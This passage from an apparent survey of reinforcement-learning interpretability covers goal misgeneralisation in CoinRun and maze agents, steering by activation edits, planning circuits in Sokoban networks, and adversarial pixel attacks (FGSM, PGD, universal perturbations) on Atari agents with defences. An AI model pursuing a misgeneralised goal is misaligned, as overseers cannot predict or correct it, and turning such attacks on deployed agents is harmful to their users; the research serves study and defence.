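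The critic does not reveal the agent's goal either. Its value estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues then built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, but the agent went through and kept moving right in all 114 cases. Anyone inferring the agent's goal from those estimates would have expected it to stop. This mismatch between values and actions cannot arise in DQN, which picks its actions directly from its value estimates.

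To separate a wrong goal from a loss of skill, the researchers compare two explanations of a path $\tau$. One treats the player as an agent pursuing some reward function $R$, and the other treats it as a "device" $d$, a fixed rule that turns observations into actions without any aim:

$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{device}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

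The weights $\eta$ give the plausibility of each reward function or device before anyone sees the path. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the new situation while the first probability is, on average, higher than the second. In a small grid world, the calculation gave paths to the goal's old location a probability of over 99.9% of being goal-directed, compared with 7% for paths that wandered until they hit a memorised route. The researchers generated these paths by simple rules, so the test covers only clear cases. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

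### Object features in a CoinRun network

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) had already examined the internals of a PPO network trained on ordinary CoinRun, where the coin also lies at the end of each level. After about 2 billion training steps, their agent failed about 1 level in 200. It was rewarded only for reaching the coin, so its value estimate was roughly the probability of finishing the level.

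They calculated how much each activation in a hidden layer contributed to that estimate. If $A(x)$ stands for the layer's activations on screen $x$, and $F$ for the part of the network that turns them into a value, the contributions are

$$A(x) \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F\big(\alpha A(x)\big)\,d\alpha$$

The integral tracks how the value responds as all the activations grow from zero to their actual size, and the contributions add up to $F(A(x)) - F(0)$. The researchers then grouped channels whose contributions tended to occur together. In the third of the five convolutional layers, the resulting features matched recognisable objects, such as coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left.

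These features helped explain some errors in the agent's value estimate, which Hilton and colleagues call "hallucinations". Once, the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, had activated the coin feature. Another time it fell from 94% to 85% because the agent's own crouching figure had activated the buzzsaw feature. These errors were too brief to affect the agent's behaviour.

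To test the features causally, the researchers edited the network's weights. If $v$ is the direction in activation space that corresponds to a feature, the matrix

$$P = I - \frac{vv^\top}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

removes that direction and leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged. They built $P$ into the next layer's weights and ran each version on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels failed, by cause:

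| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original network, buzzsaws invisible | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Each edit mainly increased the failures it was meant to cause, which is much stronger evidence than a saliency map. Enemies can change direction, which may explain the extra collisions with right-moving ones. But the agent still avoided buzzsaws far better after the edit than when they were invisible, so the network evidently had other ways of detecting them that the researchers had not found.

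A coin feature also doesn't show that the agent is pursuing coins. Hilton and colleagues point out that coins and long walls appear together at the end of every level. If the value estimate should rise by 2 percentage points there, the network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both versions give the same estimate on every ordinary level and differ only when someone separates the coin from the wall, as Langosco and colleagues later did.

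### The diversity hypothesis

The features that Hilton and colleagues could interpret were about objects, whose arrangement varies from level to level in CoinRun. The game's visual patterns and rules vary little, and the features in the earlier and later layers were hard to interpret. The researchers therefore proposed the diversity hypothesis, which is that people can usually interpret a network's features of a certain kind, such as those for objects, if the training data vary enough in that respect, but not otherwise. To test this, they trained a network on only 100 levels, and its features were much harder to interpret. The network seemed to have memorised how long each level lasted, and its features picked out irrelevant background objects.

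Two researchers rated the features of networks trained on different numbers of levels. On average, they judged about 20% of features interpretable with 100 training levels and 84% with 100,000. The networks' success rate on unfamiliar levels rose from about 63% to 99%. The ratings were subjective, and for one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher found 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The raters could also sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

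Even if it is correct, diversity of this kind does not prevent goal misgeneralisation. The levels on which the later agents learned to ignore the coin also had varied layouts, but the coin was always in the same place relative to the end of the level. A network can therefore have readable features for every object without those features showing which object the agent will pursue.

### Steering a maze agent

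Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one of the maze agents, a network with 3.5 million parameters. In training, the cheese had always been in the 5 by 5 region at the top right. They tested the agent in about 5,000 mazes that forced it to choose between the cheese and the corner. It went to the cheese in 71.4% of them, so it was not simply heading for the corner.

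A statistical model using only three distances raised the accuracy to 82.4%. The agent's choice depended on its straight-line distance to the cheese, even after allowing for the number of steps needed to reach it. The researchers conclude that the agent pursues different goals in different circumstances, and that being visually close to the cheese helps trigger its pursuit of the cheese.

Researchers found that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network had activations that peaked at the cheese's position. They replaced these activations with ones recorded in another maze. The agent's most probable action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence behaviour mostly, but not entirely, through the cheese's location.

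Mini and colleagues could also redirect the agent by editing its activations. Raising just one of that layer's 32,768 activations to 5.5 often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze instead of to the cheese. This worked best for places near the route to the top right corner and failed for some others. To measure the effect, they took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves leading to each target square. In 13 by 13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the real cheese had a stronger effect than either edit, so other parts of the network must also track it.

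Turner, one of the team, describes a broader intervention on the same network. The researchers recorded the activations in the same maze with and without cheese, and called the difference the "cheese vector". When they subtracted this vector from the activations, the agent ignored the cheese. Adding a similar "top right vector" drew the agent towards the corner.

Mini and colleagues describe the channels as representations of a goal, but the channels may just record where the cheese is, while later layers determine whether the agent goes there. This would also explain the effect of the edits, since changing the record would be like moving the cheese on the screen. Consistent with this, the agent sometimes ignores the edited location, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese. The difference matters to an overseer because a record of the cheese's location doesn't show when the agent will prefer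 the corner.

The method may not transfer to other agents either. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, examines an agent that had to collect blue, green and red keys in that order before reaching a gem. With all the locks removed, it still went for the blue key first 93% of the time. All the targets shared the same channels, which responded to them at different strengths. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made the agent go for the green key 94% of the time, but nobody could have predicted which number would select which key. According to the summary, such an edit may also exploit a mechanism that the network does not use in normal play.

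### Predicting preferences from training history

The work above starts with a finished network. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) instead tried to predict what an agent would pursue from a description of its training. Their agents learned with PPO to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in 8 by 8 mazes, using a network with the same layer arrangement as the 2015 DQN. Twelve agents trained on one goal for 3 million steps, and another 96 then trained on a second goal for 3 million more.

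Brown and Young put each of the 108 agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They used 24 objects, including some colours and shapes that had never been goals, which makes 276 possible pairs, and ran 100 episodes for each pair. None of these agents had ever had to choose between two objects, so their choices could have been haphazard. To find out, the researchers gave each object a score $s$ for each agent and assumed that

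$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Suppose an agent picks a red cross over a blue ring 75% of the time, and the ring over a black plus sign 75% of the time. The scores in both pairs then differ by 1.1, so the cross should score 2.2 higher than the plus sign, and the agent should pick it over the plus sign 90% of the time. An agent with inconsistent preferences would break this pattern.

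Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of each agent's pairs and predicted the rest. Across a larger set of 298 agents, including some trained with a worthless second object in the maze, the scores correctly predicted the preferred object 89.73% of the time, excluding near-ties. The agents' preferences were therefore largely consistent, but because the scores came from the agents' own choices, this result doesn't measure how well training history predicts those preferences.

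The preferences also depended on the order of training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained on the red cross alone. Brown and Young connect these results with the loss of plasticity that also affects DQN.

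### Latent policy gradients

To explain these patterns, Brown and Young simulate training with ten numbers in place of the network's 4.8 million weights. They call the method latent policy gradients. The ten numbers form a vector $w$, and an object with features $\phi$ has the value

$$V(\phi) = \phi \cdot Sw$$

The matrix $S$ controls how quickly the simulated agent learns to value each feature, and how far training on one feature affects another. With a single goal in the maze, the probability of reaching it is $p = e^V/(1+e^V)$. The method then adjusts $w$ step by step to increase

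$$J = p + \tau\,h(p)$$

where $h(p)$ is the entropy, which is largest when $p$ is one half. This second term stops the value from growing forever. Increasing $J$ pushes the goal's value towards $1/\tau$, and after that there is nothing more to learn. A second training stage starts from the values the first has left behind.

A simplified case shows why early goals persist. Suppose that all features are equally easy to learn, all values start at zero, and training stops when the goal's value reaches 1.4:

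| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Red cross | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.05 | 0.70 | 0.35 |

When the second stage begins, red already contributes 0.70, so the red cross needs only another 0.70, which red and cross share equally. Red therefore ends up stronger and cross weaker than after training on the red cross alone. Diamond's value doesn't change, because nothing in the second stage penalises it.

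The fitted matrix $S$ also indicates that some features are easier to learn than others. Crosses had the most influence and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the least. Shape generally mattered more than colour, whereas the agent of Langosco and colleagues had followed colour when it chose the yellow gem. Even in the new mazes, the agent trained on a red diamond responded more to red than to the diamond shape. A general rule that networks prefer shape, or colour, would therefore be a poor guide to any one agent's behaviour.

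Predictions from the training description picked the preferred object in 87.71% of clear cases when "neither object" counted as an outcome, and in 79.03% when the researchers excluded it. The second figure is the fairer one to compare with 89.73%, but even that makes the method look better than it is, because Brown and Young had fitted the model to the same agents. For training histories held back from fitting, they report only a measure of prediction error, which averaged 0.153, compared with 0.151 on the fitted data and 0.368 for random guessing, so the model did more than memorise the agents.

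A model fitted only to agents with one training stage also predicted those with two stages much better than random guessing did (an error of 0.185, against 0.378). But on the full data, a version that ignored the order of the stages had an error of 0.153, nearly as low as the proposed model's 0.151. The order effects are real, but they account for little of the variation, and the method may not capture them fully.

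### Whether training history can replace inspection

Unlike inspection, forecasting from training history lets engineers predict an agent's goal before they train it. If they predict that an early goal will survive a second stage of training, they can change the training or plan a test for that goal. Mini and colleagues could look for cheese channels only once they had a trained network, and they still did not find every part that tracked the cheese.

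However, the forecast describes what a kind of training tends to produce. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, so their data cannot show how much agents with the same training would differ. If chance in training affects which goal an agent learns, we can't be sure what a particular agent will do from a description of its training, and someone has to test or inspect that agent. Even in these mazes, when an agent reached one of the two objects, the method was wrong about one in five clear preferences.

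The model also needed a lot of data. Brown and Young fitted its 57 settings to the behaviour of 298 agents, each tested in 27,600 episodes. That is practical in a small maze, but not with hundreds of copies of an expensive robot controller. Fitting the model to small agents and applying it to a large one would require evidence that both generalise alike, but Brown and Young tested only one network design, one algorithm and one kind of maze.

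The maze also makes the hardest part of the problem easy, because its designers already knew that colour and shape were the features that mattered. They assumed that an object's value is the sum of its features' values. They also placed the goals at random, so the model needs no number for position. That model would have failed on an agent trained on CoinRun, because the agent had learned to pursue a position, the right-hand end of the level.

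## Sokoban: a network whose plans can be read

The cheese channels in the maze agent tracked a goal's location but not the agent's route to it. In agents that play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, researchers have read the planned route from the network, square by square and up to 50 moves ahead. These agents are model-free and have no search procedure like MuZero's, yet they form plans internally and act on them.

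### The puzzle and the DRC network

A Sokoban level is a grid of walls and floor with four boxes and four targets. The player must push every box onto a target and cannot pull boxes. A box pushed into a corner can't be moved again, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable long before the player runs out of moves. Pushing the nearest box to the nearest target often blocks the way to another box.

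Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) on 900,000 such levels. In a ConvLSTM, unlike R2D2's LSTM, the memory has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers for each square. The values of one of these numbers across the whole board make up a channel. Each layer updates a square from the square itself and its eight neighbours. The standard version of DRC has three layers and runs all three of them three times before every move:

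$$s_t = f\big(f(f(s_{t-1}, i_t), i_t), i_t\big)$$

Here $s$ is the memory of all three layers, $i_t$ is the encoded board, and $f$ is one pass through the layers. The memory carries over to the next move, so the network can continue an earlier computation. An output layer turns the final grid into a value estimate and a probability for each move.

The agent earns 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it puts on a target. It loses 1 for taking a box off a target and a small amount for each move. It learned with IMPALA's model-free training algorithm. After a billion steps it solved 99% of unfamiliar levels, compared with 96% for a large convolutional network without recurrence. It had trained only on levels with four boxes, but its success rate dropped by just 3.5% on levels with seven.

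### Extra thinking time

Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour. A planner should handle new situations, learn from limited data and do better when it has more time to compute. To test the last point, they made the agent wait up to ten steps at the start of a level while its network kept running. They used medium-difficulty levels, each of which an earlier agent had failed ten times. Waiting raised the solve rate by about 5%, but it did not help a simpler LSTM without a grid-shaped memory.

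In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC agent and found that six thinking steps raised its success rate from 76.6% to 81.3%. This may be partly because each convolution passes information only one square further, so the network needs several passes to connect distant parts of the board.

The trained agent often walked in a circle without touching a box, which gave it more time to plan, although each step carried a penalty of 0.1 points. Most of these circles began in the first five moves, and forcing the agent to think for six steps eliminated about three quarters of the early ones. Probes showed that the network's plan improved faster during the circles than at comparable moments elsewhere. Someone watching the agent would probably have mistaken the circling for a fault.

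These results show that the network performs better with extra computation, but they don't show what it computes. Learned rules of thumb might also work better after a few more passes.

### Reading future moves from single squares

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for planning inside the network. They define an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

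They hypothesised that the network stores two facts about every square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The researchers could know the correct values only after the agent had finished the level, so a probe that reads them earlier is predicting the agent's behaviour.

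Their linear probes received the 32 numbers stored at one square in one layer. With five possible answers, such a probe has only 160 weights, too few to work out a route itself. Baseline probes trained on the raw contents of the same square did far worse, but they are easy to beat because they have no information about the square's surroundings. Stronger evidence is that probes given a 3 by 3 patch of the network's memory did hardly better than those given one square, although the baseline improved a lot with the larger patch. The network had evidently gathered the relevant information at the square itself.

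When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Over successive passes, several paths grew at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets. Some changes to the paths suggested that the network was evaluating its plans. In one level, it first planned to push a box down a short corridor, then switched to a longer route. The short route would have cut the agent off from another box. When two paths led to the same target, the network redirected one of them.

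The network drew paths even when the researchers had removed the agent from the board, though it sometimes lost them later. When a new wall blocked a planned route, the network found another. It was less reliable when removing a wall opened a shorter route, and in some levels it kept the old plan.

These are selected examples, many of them from hand-made levels, but one experiment measured the effect. The researchers built levels with a box and a target at the end of a corridor, a second target at its entrance and another box right next to the entrance. Pushing the nearby box onto the nearby target earns a point but permanently blocks the corridor. The agent needed no thinking steps to solve at least half of the levels when the corridor was two squares long, and three steps when it was 14 squares long. This is expected if the network has to extend a path back from the far end before it can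 detect that the entrance must stay open.

### Sending the agent the long way round

To find out whether the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues edited them. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box by a short or a long route. Without interference it took the short one. They shifted the network's memory at chosen squares along directions found by their probes, as Zhang later did with IRIS. In this way they wrote "never" onto squares of the short route and an arrow onto the start of the long one. An edit succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with random directions of similar length:

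| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe | Agent's route, random | Box's route, probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Zhang's test had no such control. The control matters here because some random directions diverted the agent fairly often. The probe directions still worked much better, and probes applied after the edit showed that the network had extended the inserted arrow into a complete new plan.

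The levels were simple, however. On standard hard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues report that they needed a more precise edit to see an effect. Even then, editing a box's planned direction changed the push as intended in 49.3% of cases, or 82.5% if they tried all three alternative directions and counted success in any of them. The network seemed to resist pushes that would obviously have trapped a box. Edits to the agent's own planned direction worked in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% when success in any alternative direction counted.

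### Path channels

A probe combines many channels, and some of them may merely correlate with the plan. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, therefore inspected all 96 channels of the 2024 agent by hand, 32 in each layer. They found that individual channels hold the plan. In a box-right channel, for example, a strong activation at a square means that the agent will push a box right from there. The researchers then edited the channels of various groups at 10,000 moments in play and counted how often the agent took a different action that they had chosen:

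| Group | Channels | What the activations mark | Edits that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Squares from which a box will move in one direction | 86.3% |
| Agent movement | 10 | Squares from which the agent will move in one direction | 53.2% |
| Combined path | 29 | Planned moves in several directions | Not given |
| Grid next action | 4 | The next move, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
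| Pooled next action | 4 | The next move, copied to every square | 99.7% |
| Entity | 8 | Targets, and sometimes boxes or the agent | Not given |
| Unlabelled | 21 | No pattern the researchers could identify | Not given |

The scores near 100% are the least surprising, since those channels lie just before the output and only pass on the next move. The 86.3% for box movement is better evidence of a plan, because these channels also represent pushes many moves away. Some cover roughly the next ten moves and others the next 10 to 50. The network needs both when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel stores the later push until the earlier one is over, and then a short-term channel represents it.

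An ablation tested whether the agent depends on this stored information. Before each step, the researchers set a channel's old value to zero and let the network recompute it from the current board, which erased what the channel had stored but left it working. Doing this to the 59 path channels (the box, agent and combined groups) lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Part of that difference could come from the larger number of path channels, so the researchers also tried erasing a random 37 of them, and the solve rate still fell by 41.3%. The 10.5% drop shows that the other channels also matter somewhat.

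### How the network builds and prunes a path

Because each channel has a readable meaning, so do the weights between channels, which form 3 by 3 filters called kernels. Taufeeque and colleagues found kernels in the box-right channels that copy an activation one square to the right, which extends a path forward from a box. Others copy it one square to the left, which extends a path backward from a target. Turning kernels, which pass activation from one direction's channel to another's, are weaker than the straight ones, so paths tend to turn only when they cannot continue straight.

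Suppose a box lies above and to the left of its target, with open floor between them. It can go down and then right, or right and then down. The researchers followed the network through a case like this:

1. During the first move, kernels that respond to the picture of the board mark the start of both paths at the box and the end of both at the target. At the box's square, "down" and "right" are about equally active.
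2. In the following passes, straight kernels lengthen all these segments and turning kernels carry them round the corners. Negative values at the target and at obstacles stop them from growing too far.
3. The direction channels at the box's square suppress one another while each reinforces itself. "Down" reinforces itself slightly more than "right", and by the last pass of the second move it has won.
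4. An agent-movement channel copies the planned downward push one square higher, because the agent has to stand above the box to push it down. Other agent-movement channels connect that square to the agent's position.
5. The next-action channels pick out the move at the agent's own square and spread it over the whole grid, and the output layer turns it into an action.
6. After a push, the new picture of the board cancels the activation at the square the box has left, and the rest of the plan remains.

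The competition in the third step can break a tie. Suppose the activations for "down" and "right" both start at 1. In each pass, "down" keeps 0.6 of its activation, "right" keeps 0.5, and each loses 0.2 times the other's activation. The activations are 0.40 and 0.30 after one pass, 0.18 and 0.07 after two, and 0.09 and about zero after three. In the real network, new input from the board keeps the stronger activation from fading. When the researchers cut the connections between the two channels, both plans stayed active.

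The same kernels also remove bad paths. In a 20 by 20 level, a path growing backward from the target passed a junction, went up, turned and hit a wall. The wall produced a negative value, which the kernels passed back along the path just as they pass positive ones. The path weakened until another branch, which led to a solution, took over at the junction. When the researchers forced the value at the wall to be positive, the network planned a route through the wall. A similar edit in 512 other levels preserved the neighbouring part of a plan in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels, but only 48.9% for short-term ones, where negative values have other uses too.

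Understanding the mechanism also helped repair a failure. The network had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, and on a 40 by 40 version of the same level its paths faded after 10 to 15 squares. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that maintain and extend the paths by a constant, and the agent solved the level without retraining. The repair is sensitive to the choice of constant. The paper's main text gives it as 1.4, but the appendix gives 1.2 and shows a 40 by 40 board on which 1.4 sent the plan into a loop. They also had to replace the output layer, which accepts only boards of the original size, with a small probe.

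### Whether the network searches

Bush and colleagues call this process search. In a 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues reserve that word for generating several plans, estimating the value of each and choosing the best, and they conclude with low confidence that the network does not do this. They found no representation of a plan's value, and the number of thinking steps a level needed did not correlate with the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine.

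The 2025 paper takes a position in between. It likens the strength of a path's activation to a value, because targets raise it, obstacles lower it and the network chooses the path with the stronger activation. But this value does not account for length, even though the agent loses 0.1 points with every move. The network usually chooses short paths because they connect first. To show this, the researchers loaded two unfinished paths into its memory, 7 and 13 squares long, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one.

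On this basis, Taufeeque and colleagues present the agent as a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues a goal of its own through internal reasoning. The label fits only if a contest between activations counts as optimisation. The experiment with the two paths is useful either way, because anyone who knew only the reward would have predicted the shorter path, and would have been right on almost every ordinary level.

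### What remains unexplained

The 21 unlabelled channels are more than a fifth of the total. Taufeeque and colleagues also can't explain when the agent interrupts its work on one box to move another, or why shifting an obstacle or the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan. An overseer could therefore read the current plan fairly well and still fail to predict which plan the network would form on a slightly different board. The main features recurred in four more networks trained from different random starting weights, so they are not an accident of one training run.

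The puzzle and the architecture both made the work easier. DRC's memory preserves the board's grid, so the researchers knew where to look for a fact about a given square. Boxes and targets are obvious places for a path to begin and end, and nothing moves unless the agent moves it. The agents also received each square's contents separately, so they did not have to find objects in an image. Bush and colleagues' agent received seven numbers per square, and Taufeeque and colleagues' agent received one coloured pixel per square.

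The later studies did not examine Atari agents, although Guez and colleagues had trained DRC on five Atari games and achieved state-of-the-art scores in three. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban network without recurrence, and preliminary probing results in a small version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

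### What Agent57 or MuZero would have to show

The three criteria apply to any agent, but each would be harder to test in Atari. For Agent57 in Montezuma's Revenge, researchers would first have to guess what a plan consists of, perhaps the next room or object the agent will reach. A probe on the LSTM's memory would have to predict these well in advance, and more accurately than probes on the screen or on an untrained network. The LSTM's memory has no map-like layout to help researchers find a plan. Accurate predictions might also reflect habit, because an agent that always takes the same route is predictable even if it doesn't plan.

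The researchers would therefore have to block the usual route in the emulator and check whether the predicted route changes before the agent reaches the obstacle. Finally, they would have to show that writing a different destination into the memory sends the agent there more often than random edits do. They would need to repeat these tests for several of Agent57's 32 policies, since a plan for reaching new rooms may differ from a plan for scoring points.

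MuZero's search already produces explicit sequences of actions, but its policy network often plays nearly as well without them. To find out whether that network forms a plan before the search begins, researchers could turn the search off and probe the latent state of the current screen for moves that are still far ahead. They could then edit the plan to test whether the agent follows it, but they would have to repeat the edit at every decision because MuZero encodes each new screen afresh, which discards the change. They would also have to check that the edited plan persists when the search is turned back on.

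## Altered images: small pixel changes that change an agent's action

The Sokoban researchers redirected their agents by editing the network's memory. An attacker can also redirect an agent by changing the image it receives, without altering its network. An adversarial perturbation is a change too small for a person to notice that the attacker chooses, usually using the network's gradient, to alter the agent's action. Unlike the lazy opponent in Pong, it changes only what the agent sees, not the game itself.

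### How tiny changes add up

Suppose a network's preference for "up" over "down" were a weighted sum of pixel values, $w \cdot x$. An attacker who could change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$ could reduce this preference by lowering the pixels with positive weights by $\epsilon$ and raising those with negative weights by $\epsilon$. The preference would fall by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values.

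DQN's input holds 28,224 brightness values, scaled here to run from 0 to 1. Suppose every weight is 0.01 or −0.01 and "up" leads "down" by 0.2. Changing each value by 0.001 in the right direction lowers the lead by 0.001 × 0.01 × 28,224 ≈ 0.28, which puts "down" ahead by 0.08. If the directions were random, most of the changes would cancel out, and the lead would typically move by only 0.0017. The chosen changes move the lead 168 times as far, although each value changes by the same amount in both cases.

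Real networks are not linear, but many are nearly so over short distances. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) relies on this:

$$\eta = \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the perturbation, $x$ the image, $\theta$ the network's weights and $y$ its output. The loss $J$ grows as the network assigns less probability to its preferred action. The gradient shows whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the loss, and every value then changes by the full $\epsilon$ in that direction.

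### Attacks on Atari agents

In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), Huang, Papernot and colleagues tried this method on Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained agents with DQN, A3C and TRPO, a policy-gradient method that preceded PPO. For each game and algorithm, they trained five networks from different random starting weights, attacked up to three of the best, and averaged the scores over ten games.

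All three algorithms produced vulnerable agents. A change of 0.001 per pixel often cut the score by half or more. DQN agents were the most vulnerable, especially in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

Computers usually store brightness in 256 levels, so one level is 1/255 of the full range, or about 0.004. A change of 0.001 disappears when the image is saved in this format. An attacker using so small a change would have to alter the numbers on their way into the network. Fooling a camera would take larger changes, although Huang and colleagues suggest that paint on a road might confuse a self-driving car.

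Other attacks concentrated the same total change on a few pixels. At $\epsilon = 0.001$ the total is about 28, enough to turn 28 black values white. These attacks lowered scores the most, but a person could see the changes. In one Pong example, the perturbation added a fake ball below the real one, and the DQN agent missed the real ball.

An attacker may not have the target's weights, so Huang and colleagues calculated perturbations on one network and used them against another. These perturbations worked less well than ones calculated on the target itself, particularly when the two networks had learned with different algorithms, but they still lowered scores significantly in most games. Keeping an agent's weights secret is therefore only a partial defence.

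### One perturbation for many screens and games

The FGSM attack calculates a new perturbation for every frame. Korkmaz (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, tested whether one would do for a whole game. She trained Double DQN agents, calculated a perturbation for a single random frame, and added it to every frame of another episode. She also tried perturbations calculated in a different game. In the table, 0% is the agent's normal score and 100% is the score from choosing the worst action every time:

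| Game | New perturbation each frame | One from the same game | One from another game | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Heist | 64.6% | 76.4% | 49.6% | 7.8% |
| Road Runner | 82.1% | 96.1% | 81.6% | 2.7% |
| James Bond | 9.8% | 61.2% | 91.0% | 3.8% |
| Crazy Climber | 75.0% | 98.0% | 99.3% | 5.4% |
| Time Pilot | 81.5% | 51.7% | 31.2% | 3.1% |
| Pong | 99.5% | 100% | 94.6% | 4.5% |

Random noise of the same overall size did little harm, so the direction of the change mattered far more than its size. In James Bond, using the same perturbation in every frame did more damage than using a new one each time. The fixed perturbation kept pushing the agent towards the same action, which stopped it from jumping far enough over obstacles.

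Transfer between games is less certain than the table suggests. When another standard method was used to calculate the perturbations, perturbations from a different game still had an impact of over 90% in Road Runner and Pong, but only 30% in James Bond and less than 4% in the other three games.

Korkmaz concludes that agents trained on different Atari games learn some of the same "non-robust features". These features help a network choose actions, but people can't recognise them and small changes easily disrupt them. The agents were all variants of DQN, so similarities between their networks may also contribute. Either way, an attacker could prepare one pattern in advance and wouldn't need to calculate anything while the agent was running.

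### Training an agent to keep its action

An obvious defence is to train on perturbed images. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) found in preliminary tests that retraining this way made a Pong agent more resistant to FGSM. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) tested a stronger attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small gradient steps and keeps the result within the permitted range. Under this attack, a DQN agent that had trained with half its frames under attack still lost every point in Pong. Without an attack it scored only 10.1, compared with 21 for ordinary DQN.

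Zhang and colleagues describe the problem as a state-adversarial decision process. The game is in a true state $s$, but an adversary shows the agent a state from a permitted set $B(s)$. The agent acts on what it sees, and the game continues from the true state.

In such a process, there may be no policy that is best in every state. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three states and two actions, in which the adversary can make any state look like any other. The policy that is best without an adversary is worth 100 in each state, but the adversary can reduce this to 0 by making the agent always choose the wrong action. Choosing at random is worth 50 in every state, whatever the agent sees. Always taking the first action is worth 100 in two states and 0 in the third. A designer must therefore decide which states matter more.

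They also prove a limit on how much the worst adversary can cost a policy $\pi$:

$$\max_s\big[V_\pi(s) - \tilde V_\pi(s)\big] \le \alpha \max_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\, \pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big)$$

$V_\pi$ is the value without the adversary and $\tilde V_\pi$ is the value with it. $D_{TV}$ measures how much the action probabilities differ between the true state and the displayed one. For DQN, it is 0 if the preferred action stays the same and 1 if it changes. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, $\alpha$ is 19,802, but no two returns can differ by more than 200. So the limit is informative for DQN only if no permitted change alters any action.

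Their version of DQN, SA-DQN, trains the network towards that condition by adding a penalty to the usual loss:

$$\sum_s \max\Big\{\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\;\max_{a\ne a^*}\big[Q(\hat s,a)-Q(\hat s,a^*)\big],\; -c\Big\}$$

Here $a^*$ is the action the network scores highest on the true image. The inner part searches for the permitted image on which a rival action scores highest relative to $a^*$. If the rival leads by 0.2 on that image, the penalty is 0.2, and training lowers the rival's score. Once $a^*$ leads by a small margin $c$ even on the worst image, the penalty stops affecting the weights.

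Finding the worst image exactly is too hard. One version of SA-DQN searches for it with PGD, which may miss it. The other uses a convex relaxation, a simplified calculation that gives an upper limit on how well any other action could score against $a^*$ on any permitted image. If $a^*$ still scores highest at that limit, no permitted change can alter the action, which then has a certificate.

Zhang and colleagues trained agents for 6 million frames and allowed the attacker to change each pixel by one brightness level:

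| Game | Ordinary DQN, normal → attacked | SA-DQN with PGD | SA-DQN with relaxation | Actions certified (relaxation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 → −21.0 | 21.0 → 21.0 | 21.0 → 21.0 | 100% |
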